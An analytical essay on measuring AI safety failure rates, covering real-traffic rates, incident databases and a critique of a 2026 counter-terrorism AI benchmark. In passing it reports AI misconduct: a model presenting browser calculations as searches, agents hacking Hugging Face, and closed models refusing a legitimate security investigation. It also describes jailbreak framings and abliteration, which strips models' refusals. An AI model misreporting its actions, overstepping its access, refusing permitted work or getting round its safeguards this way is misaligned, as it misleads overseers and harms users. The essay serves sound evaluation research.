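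Even these samples are too small for the rarest failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as in stratified sampling.

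The bound also assumes the tester would notice a single failure. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed their search would reliably find only those that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These assumptions raised their upper bound to about 1 in 35,000, from about 1 in 233,000 under the simple rule.

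### Failure rates in real traffic

Developers can measure failures in use directly because they have the conversations. Williams and colleagues published rates for several OpenAI models, alongside the same models' results on the challenging prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Unsafe responses to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in real traffic |
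| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 did much worse on violence than on sexual content in the test, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violent content, presumably because users ask for sexual content far more often. With a 10% cut-off, the model would fail on violence and pass on sexual content. The test's zero failure rates for non-violent wrongdoing and extremism are also misleading, because the model did help with both in real traffic.

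The denominator in the table is replies, not conversations or users. In a conversation with ten replies, the chance that at least one is unsafe could be up to ten times the rate in the table. Small rates can still mean many failures, since 3.7 in 100,000 comes to 37,000 in a billion replies.

The figures cover ChatGPT conversations with the model's "Thinking" version from 12 to 26 March 2026. They leave out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, other companies' programs that use the API, the coding product Codex, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. They also leave out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime may be more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse that permission, so the rates for wrongdoing could be too low.

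Grader errors could push the rates the other way. If a grader wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 safe replies, it would produce about 10 false flags per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate for self-harm. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect. OpenAI has since changed how it estimates these rates, so its figures for GPT-5.6 aren't directly comparable with these.

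A different denominator can make a rate look alarming by comparison. *Wink* (2026) reports misbehaviour in about 29% of 8,000 trajectories from a coding agent, based on automated classifiers run on 10% of a day's traffic. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps an agent takes. If each step had an independent 0.3% chance of going wrong (an invented figure), 26% of 100-step trajectories would contain at least one error. *Wink* also covers different kinds of misbehaviour, so the 29% can't show that the coding agent is less safe than ChatGPT.

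### Why incident counts can rise when systems get safer

People outside the companies mostly rely on databases of reported incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, which compiles them from news stories. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, writes that the number of reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total.

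Such a count combines at least three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per exposure × share of harms recorded

As a made-up example, suppose use doubles, harms per use fall by 25%, and the share of harms that journalists report rises by 50%. The count of reported harms rises to 2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its old level, even though each use has become safer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the actual rise in the count.

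The entries also differ greatly in how much harm they cover. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that one entry can cover a single car crash or thousands of people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could enter this as one incident or as one for each family. The scandal is also hard to assign to a year, because nobody knows exactly when the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations as children went into foster care. The database also includes near misses, such as self-driving cars that ran red lights without hitting anyone.

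### Separating harm from exposure

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate these factors. The analyst starts with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

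The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash records.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

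Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure, and the two trends then determine the class:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

If a trend is too small or uncertain to judge, the question is unclassifiable. None of the classes describes total harm, which can still grow for a "mitigating" problem if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls.

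### The self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 included a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

The estimate began with incident databases, which set a minimum for the amount of harm. A language model picked out the relevant entries in the AI Incident Database and estimated how many harms each one represented. For 2024, it found two entries, both about individual suicides, and counted them as two harms. For 2025, it found 12 entries and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total.

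Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests. The other three were composite stories, which drew on a warning from psychologists about Character.AI, an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a study of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms. The OpenAI statement and the study account for almost all of the total.

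That total doesn't seem to be a safe minimum, because the language model seems to have counted some exposure as harm. Under the question being asked, a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts counts as an opportunity for harm, and as a harm only if the chatbot responds badly. The error had little effect on the final result because the main estimate was much higher than 110,025.

For that estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They assumed the same rate for all chatbots and applied it to their estimate of weekly US users, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate how many went badly, they assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable through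 July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The size of the increase depends heavily on what the analyst counts. In this table, the first two rows come from the AI Incident Database, the next two from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the last two from the main estimate:

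| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms assessed from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Harms in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated bad conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
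| Estimated bad conversations per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

Mengesha and colleagues classed the problem as mitigating, with medium confidence. They then assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In a simulation with these margins, the problem came out as mitigating 59% of the time, unclassifiable 32% and escalating 10%.

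Even that may be too confident, because the 60%, 20% and 8% come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations about self-harm, and the estimate applies them to all relevant conversations. It probably overstates the number of bad conversations, perhaps by a lot. If it overstated them by the same factor each time, the trend would still be right, but failure rates in hard cases and ordinary use don't always change together. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the unsafe rate for self-harm fell by 72% on OpenAI's challenging prompts and by only 26% in the real traffic that Williams and colleagues measured. The direction of the estimated change is therefore more believable than its size.

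The method also works poorly for deliberate harm, because attackers don't report what they attempt and failed attacks often go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Checking news reports against crash records

California's reporting rules make it possible to check how well news-based data on self-driving cars track real events. Companies that test the cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

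They sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They did this once with the news-based incidents and once with the official collisions. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

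kappa = (15.3% − 9.7%) / (100% − 9.7%) = 0.062

Much of the disagreement has a simple cause. The news-based data had no incident at all in 54% of months, while California recorded at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match in over half of the comparisons. Minor collisions rarely make the news. The numbers of incidents and collisions were also only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for delays of up to six months in reporting didn't help much. (Abraham and colleagues describe the period as 85 months, though the dates they give span only 74, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

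They argue that experts can do better by reading the incident reports. They used the news-based entries and their own knowledge of the industry to identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points. Some of these matched shifts in the official data. But they seem to have read the reports themselves while also analysing the official data, so a panel that had never seen the crash records would be a better test.

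### Choosing a denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Health care shows that even a hospital with good records would have to choose between denominators. Santoro gives three candidates, shown here with invented numbers for a hospital that records 10 adverse outcomes:

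| Denominator | Number | Adverse outcomes per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every output of an AI model, whether or not a clinician sees it | 200,000 | 0.5 |
| Every clinical decision that an AI recommendation informed | 3,000 | 33 |
| Every patient encounter in which an AI system was active | 1,000 | 100 |

If the hospital installed software that produced another 200,000 background alerts, the rate per output would halve, but no patient would be safer. The rate per decision is harder to dilute this way, but Santoro notes that most electronic records don't mark which decisions involved AI. Encounters are the easiest to count, though counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment. None of the rates shows that AI caused the outcomes. Showing that would require comparing these patients with similar patients whose clinicians didn't use it.

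Santoro says that self-driving cars largely avoid the problem because regulators can divide crashes by miles. That seems right as far as the data go, but a denominator doesn't guarantee an answer. Abraham and colleagues had mileage figures only from December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, monthly incidents were flat and incidents per million miles fell slightly, a decline that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). They conclude that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it.

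A mile in a crowded city at night is also more dangerous than a mile on an empty road, so a company can lower its crash rate by expanding into easier areas. A comparison with human drivers needs similar roads and the same definition of a crash, because people often don't report minor bumps that a self-driving company must report. For driver-assistance systems, the analyst must also decide whether the human or the system was driving. Abraham and colleagues excluded Tesla's incidents from their expert reading because a human was supervising.

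Deaths are also rare events, so their rate is hard to estimate. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round number for illustration. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash before the 95% upper bound on its rate fell to the human rate.

### What reporting laws add

New laws will require developers to report some incidents, but they don't solve the denominator problem. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the laws as of May 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks to report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a few frontier developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

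SB 53 is already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In April 2026, Santoro had expected incident reporting to begin that August. Few incident reports on high-risk systems are now likely before the new dates. The delay doesn't cover general-purpose models.

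Once reports arrive, the number of known incidents could jump for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose 1,000 serious incidents happen each year, and authorities learn of 50 before a reporting law and 400 after it (invented numbers). The known count rises eightfold while the harm stays the same. The public count might not change, because neither state law requires public disclosure of the reports, and the EU law doesn't require authorities to combine or publish theirs. A law that covers only frontier developers could also make their systems look more dangerous than those of smaller companies.

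California's rules for self-driving cars would be a better model, since they require companies to report miles driven as well as collisions. Similar rules for chatbots would require companies to report the number of conversations for each product, preferably with an estimate of how many involved high-risk topics. These figures would help even if companies rounded them to protect commercial secrets, because a rate that is wrong by 10% is far more informative than a count with no denominator.

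### Whether test results predict failures in use

Williams and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted changes in real traffic. They compared nine categories of unsafe content across three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of these cases (54%), barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

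Three of the six misses were for extremism, where every model scored perfectly on the test, so the test could not show any change. In other cases, the test results and real use moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real traffic. Thirteen cases from one company are a small sample, and OpenAI chose these prompts to expose weaknesses, not to forecast ordinary use. Still, if a detailed failure rate for the same model predicts the direction of change this poorly, a pass or fail verdict is unlikely to do better.

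Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. It predicted exact rates less well, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation's largest error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

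Outsiders can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that this version correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would do better in about 64% of comparisons. According to Sheahan and Carroll, 95% of its predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, but errors were much larger for behaviour connected with agents' work. In ordinary chat, the method is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect a modest improvement.

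A failure share is more useful for predicting what happens when someone deliberately makes the kind of request used in the test. If eight of ten chatbots help with most such requests, a person who tries one of the ten at random will probably get help. To estimate the expected harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people make such requests, which chatbots they choose and how much the answers help them.

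## Checking a published figure: the terrorism benchmark of 2026

On 9 October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the second edition of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The headline result, that three in five AI models failed, is a failure share of 81/134. The press coverage gives enough detail to check most of the choices behind that fraction and to recalculate it under some alternatives.

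### How the October test worked

The researchers tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Each model received 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. ENTER.CO, a technology site relaying an article in WIRED, describes more than 200 requests in three rounds. The user openly declared a terrorist purpose in one round, presented the request as part of a clandestine operation in another, and claimed to be a safety researcher in a third. The suite probably consists of 209 requests, each framed in three ways, since 3 × 209 = 627.

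ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) reports that standard models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gave usable answers to an average of 1.9% of requests from a declared terrorist and 16.9% of requests from a supposed researcher. On 209 requests, that is about 4 usable answers for the terrorist and 35 for the researcher.

CBS News reports that a model failed if it gave a complete and specific answer to even one request on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. The score measures how consistently the model refuses and gives more serious subjects greater weight.

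Because of how the two parts combine, a model that fails may have answered fewer requests than one that doesn't. Suppose 127 of the 627 requests concern mass-casualty subjects and have a weight of 5, while the other 500 have a weight of 1 (invented numbers). The weights add up to 1,135. A model that completely answers one mass-casualty request and refuses everything else scores 99.6 and fails. A model that answers 113 of the lighter requests and refuses everything else scores just over 90 and doesn't fail. The testers may want this result, since they care most about mass-casualty attacks.

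Some outlets simplified the rule. Entrevue's *Terrorism* (2026) says all 81 failing models gave at least one complete answer that the researchers judged particularly dangerous, and The National also says the 81 gave a complete answer. Under the rule CBS News quotes, some of the 81 could have failed on their score alone.

Another 51 models neither failed nor passed, and The National says they gave useful advice. If the rule is as quoted, each scored at least 90 and gave no complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. They presumably gave partial answers on those subjects, or fuller answers on less serious ones.

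The coverage doesn't explain what a model has to do to pass. According to CBS News, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 and Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99. Only two models passed, both from Anthropic. Unless the testers left Falcon3-7B out of the ranking, a score of 99 wasn't enough, so the standard must be close to perfect. The National calls both passes provisional but doesn't give a reason.

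### Four failure shares from the same responses

The coverage contains at least four counts of models that did something wrong. Dividing each by 134 gives very different results:

| A model counts if it | Models | Share of 134 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a complete answer to a declared terrorist | 24 | 18% |
| Gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information | 41 | 31% |
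| Failed under the published rule | 81 | 60% |
| Did not pass | 132 | 99% |

The 18% figure (24 of 134) depends on how one reads a sentence in LBC, which reports the 41 models and then says that "24 of these models" answered a declared terrorist. If "these" means the 134 ranked models, 18% is right. If it means the 41, 18% is a minimum, because some of the other 93 models could also have answered one.

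The average standard model gave about 39 usable answers in just two of the three framings, so 41 seems too few models to have given at least four. The two figures probably cover different subjects. LBC says the answers from the 41 concerned attack planning, conventional weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Entrevue says the whole suite also includes propaganda and terrorist financing. A few very compliant models may also raise the average.

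The 99% is the least informative of the four, because a model that gave one partly useful answer in 627 counts the same as one that answered nearly everything. It does show that almost no model has a clean record on this suite, which matters if one slip is unacceptable.

Whether the 60% is fair depends partly on the researcher framing. Adam Hadley, the group's director, told The National that a model that refuses a declared terrorist but answers a declared researcher "has not been made safe. It has been made polite." He has a point, since anyone can claim to be a researcher and the test offered no proof. But real researchers also ask dangerous questions, and a developer might reasonably let a model answer some of them on less serious subjects. Publishing the failure share for each framing separately would let readers decide. The count of 24 models comes closest to this, but it may include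 complete answers on any subject, and it leaves out the score.

A verdict can also depend on the grading of a single response. If 100 of the 627 responses concerned mass-casualty subjects and the grader mistook a safe response for a complete answer once in 1,000 times (the 100 and the error rate are invented), a perfectly safe model would fail about 10% of the time. Developers could catch such mistakes if they had time to look, but Tech Against Terrorism told CBS News that it sent the companies their results on 8 October, the day before publication.

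### Whether the abliterated copies are in the count

An abliterated model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The researchers tested 13 of these models, and all failed. The models' average answer rates ranged from 87% to 92%, according to ČT24.

It isn't clear whether the 134 ranked models include the 13 abliterated ones, which no longer have their original safeguards. ČT24 divides the 162 tested models into 116 standard models, 13 fine-tuned for a particular field and the 13 without their original safeguards, which leaves 20 unexplained. No combination of these groups adds up to 134, since the standard models and one of the smaller groups make 129 and all three groups make 142. LBC calls abliterated models the "worst offenders" directly after giving the results for ranked models, which suggests that the ranking includes them but doesn't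 prove it.

The failure share can be calculated both ways. If the 134 include the abliterated models, removing them gives

(81 − 13) / (134 − 13) = 68/121 = 56%

If the 134 don't include them, adding them gives

(81 + 13) / (134 + 13) = 94/147 = 64%

So the share is 56% or 60% without abliterated models, and 60% or 64% with them. "Three in five" is a fair summary of any of these. Including or excluding these models has a larger effect on the share of models that answered a declared terrorist. Given their answer rates, all 13 abliterated models almost certainly answered. Removing them would lower that share from 18% to 9% (11/121), and adding them would raise it to 25% (37/147).

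Either way, at least 68 of the 81 failing models were not abliterated. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives the opposite impression by applying "three in five" to models without their safeguards. This makes abliterated models look safer than they are, since all 13 failed, and leaves out the failures among ordinary models.

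The same uncertainty may explain a disagreement about open and closed models. CBS News reports that open-weight models scored about the same as closed ones, while ENTER.CO reports that the big companies' closed models did better on average. Both could be true if only the second comparison counts abliterated copies as open-weight models. To use invented numbers, if 60 ordinary open-weight models average 88 points and 13 abliterated ones average 5, the combined average is about 73.

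An abliterated copy can also be seen as a test of the original model. Each original then counts once, and it fails if someone can remove its refusals. Llama 3.1 8B would fail, since its score dropped from 97 to about 3. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Hadley argues that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models, although removal is harder in larger models and can make them perform worse. If he is right, every open-weight model fails this test, and the failure share is at least the share of open-weight models on the list, which was 23 of 27, or 85%, in the group's July pilot.

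A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs that last figure, but someone choosing between hosted chatbots doesn't, because other people's altered copies don't affect how those chatbots respond. It is probably best to leave the abliterated copies out of the main share and report them in a separate row next to their originals.

### Adding 29,000 repositories

Tech Against Terrorism also found that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards in late September, CBS News reports. Suppose a tester added all of them to the 134 ranked models and counted each as a failure:

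(81 + 29,000) / (134 + 29,000) = 99.8%

If all 134 ranked models had passed, the result would still have been 99.5%. It would have depended almost entirely on which models were included in the population, and no developer could have changed it noticeably by making its own model safer.

Nobody has tested the 29,000, and a label such as "uncensored" is only the uploader's claim. All 13 of the abliterated models tested failed, which is some evidence about the rest. If the 13 were a random sample, the 95% lower limit on the failure share for the whole group would be about 79%, and the combined share would also be about 79%. But the coverage doesn't describe how the researchers chose the 13, and they may have picked well-known or especially effective copies.

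Many of the 29,000 could also be duplicates, and the total is only about 1% of the public model repositories that Wu and colleagues counted on Hugging Face.

The date of the list matters too. According to ENTER.CO, an abliterated version of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024, and now takes under three. A tester who lists models a week after their release would find many more abliterated copies now than in 2024, even if the original models hadn't changed.

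For deliberate misuse, the capability of the best copy matters more than the number of copies. The 99.8% is therefore less worrying than the October report's statement, as reported by CBS News, that some downloadable abliterated models are only months behind the frontier.

### Why July and October don't show a trend

Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot on 1 July 2026. It tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and collected almost 2,500 responses, about 92 per model. Two of the 27 models were abliterated. The prompts, all in English, covered only 26 of the roughly 150 types of terrorist misuse on the group's list.

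The pilot also used three framings. According to Hadley's article, one stated a harmful purpose, one gave no specific purpose and one came from a supposed researcher. In October, the clandestine-operation framing seems to have replaced the one with no specific purpose.

Each pilot prompt got one response, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. Hadley calls this "single-shot". The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) explains the term as giving the model an example of the task before the prompt. That technique is usually called one-shot prompting, and the article's explanation could lead readers to wrongly conclude that the testers had coached the models.

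The biggest change was in what counted as a bad response. In the July pilot, the researchers ran equivalent web searches for each prompt and graded how far the model's answer went beyond what a competent person could find. According to CBS News, the October benchmark measured only whether a model supplied what the user had requested, not whether anyone could use the answer. An answer that repeated the first page of search results could therefore count as a bad response in October but not in July.

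The pilot's press release also warned that a refusal rate is not a safety rating, because the severity of the help matters more than how often a model declines. The October score is a refusal rate weighted by the severity of the subject, so a vague answer and a detailed one on the same subject could lower it equally unless the graders also scored how much each answer revealed.

With all these differences, the two editions can support almost any trend:

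| What is compared | July | October | Apparent trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The headline figures | About a third of responses | 60% of models | Much worse |
| Models that gave a serious answer or failed | 15 of 27 (56%) | 81 of 134 (60%) | Little change |
| Answers to a user who declared a harmful purpose | 17% | 1.9% | Much better |
| Answers to a supposed researcher | 42% | 16.9% | Better |

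The 15 models in the second row each gave at least one answer on explosives or on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine of them also gave accurate, actionable content. If only those nine counted as failures, the July failure share would be 33%, and it would seem to have nearly doubled by October.

The apparent improvement in the third row is partly a composition effect. The October figures cover only standard models, while the July figures seem to include the two abliterated models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If those two complied at the same rates in every framing and each model got the same number of prompts, the July figure for the other 25 is

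(27 × 17% − 89% − 100%) / 25 = 11%

That still leaves a large gap between 11% and 1.9%. Some of it could be a real improvement, but different models, prompts and grading could also account for it.

The longer suite has the opposite effect, raising the failure share. By the repeated-attempt formula, a model with an independent 0.2% chance of giving a disqualifying answer to each request would give at least one in 17% of 92-request tests and in over 70% of 627-request tests. The real difference would be smaller, because a single answer disqualifies a model only if it is on a mass-casualty subject.

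Some model families, including Claude, Llama and Falcon3, appeared in both editions. If the same versions are still available, Tech Against Terrorism could run them through both suites to compare the two editions. It could also apply the October failure rule to the stored July responses, or at least the half of the rule based on one complete answer.

### The case for the test and the objections to it

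Hadley mainly argues that developers can't keep dangerous knowledge out of capable models but can control what the models provide, and that almost nobody measures this for terrorism. Governments' pre-release reviews concentrate on other risks, and general safety tests miss much of what terrorists do day to day. According to Hadley's article, models in the pilot refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of requests about operational security and autonomous operations.

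He also wants public rankings so that parents, schools and companies can choose safer models. An average score or a pass from a secret test would help them less. Hadley told CBS News that the benchmark cost $500, which makes it hard for a large developer to argue that it can't afford something similar.

A common objection to such tests is that the information is already on the internet. The pilot's comparison with web searches answered this well, but unfortunately the October edition seems to have dropped it. Hadley adds that, beyond supplying facts, a model can correct a would-be attacker's misunderstandings and treat the plan as serious over a long conversation, and that these small effects may add up. Neither edition measured this. The pilot allowed only one response per prompt, and coverage of the October test doesn't mention longer conversations.

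The group's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack, linked to more than 70 deaths. One is a car bombing in New Delhi in November 2025. The National reports that a plotter had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. These cases show that terrorists use AI, but not how many of the deaths would have happened without it. There is less evidence on abliterated models. According to CBS News, the October report found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using "models", apart from one extremist chatbot. "Models" here presumably means abliterated ones, since the tracker includes cases involving ordinary models.

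Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, called the benchmark welcome but said it should be one signal among many. He objects mostly to the recommendations, which include keeping abliterated models out of public repositories. He thinks some of the recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. These objections are about policy and don't affect the count of 81 failures.

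Jernite's other objection, that "abliterated" shouldn't be treated as meaning "harmful", does bear on the count. He argues that refusals can also block useful work. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, advanced closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, apparently misclassifying the investigation as an attack, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead.

The benchmark can't detect this kind of mistake. Every request in the pilot was harmful, and the October requests seem to have been too, so a program that refused everything would get a perfect score. Adding legitimate requests on similar subjects, and publishing how often each model refuses them, would show which models scored well by refusing too much. These refusal rates would not excuse the models that gave complete answers on mass-casualty attacks.

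Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Hugging Face hosts the repositories that Tech Against Terrorism wants to restrict. Tech Against Terrorism offers its benchmark to developers and wants governments and developers to fund independent tests. Hadley also runs the company QuantSpark AI. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to publish enough detail for outsiders to check the results.

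### A statement to print beside the figure

A more precise headline would be "Of 134 AI models that Tech Against Terrorism ranked in October 2026, 81 (60%) gave a complete answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100." The statement below could accompany it. In it, "unknown" means that the press coverage doesn't give the information.

| Item | Entry for the October 2026 test |
| --- | --- |
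| Population and date | 134 ranked models, with no wider population defined in the coverage. Test dates: unknown |
| Counting unit | Individual models, apparently by version and size. Number of model families: unknown |
| Selection | Method: unknown. Whether the 134 include the 13 abliterated models: unknown. The share is 56% without them if they are included, and 64% with them if they are not |
| Failure rule | One complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90. Weights and standard for a pass: unknown |
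| Attempts | 627 requests per model, apparently 209 in three framings. Runs per request: unknown |
| Grader error | Unknown |
| Missing results | 28 of the 162 tested models have no ranking. Reason: unknown |
| Changes since the last edition | More models, a longer suite, a different framing and a different standard for bad responses. Bridging run: unknown |
| Unweighted failure share | 81/134, or 60% |
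| Usage-weighted failure share | Unknown |

Between 50% (81/162) and 67% (109/162) of all 162 models fail, depending on how many of the 28 unranked models do. If the 13 abliterated models are among those 28, the lower bound rises to 58% (94/162), because all 13 are known to fail.

Tech Against Terrorism could probably fill in most of the unknown entries from its own records. Measuring the grader's error rate would require people to check a sample of responses from each model, including refusals, if the group hasn't already done this. Calculating the usage-weighted share requires usage data from the companies and the verdict for each model. Knowing that ChatGPT and Gemini didn't pass isn't enough, because they could be among the 51 models that didn't fail either.
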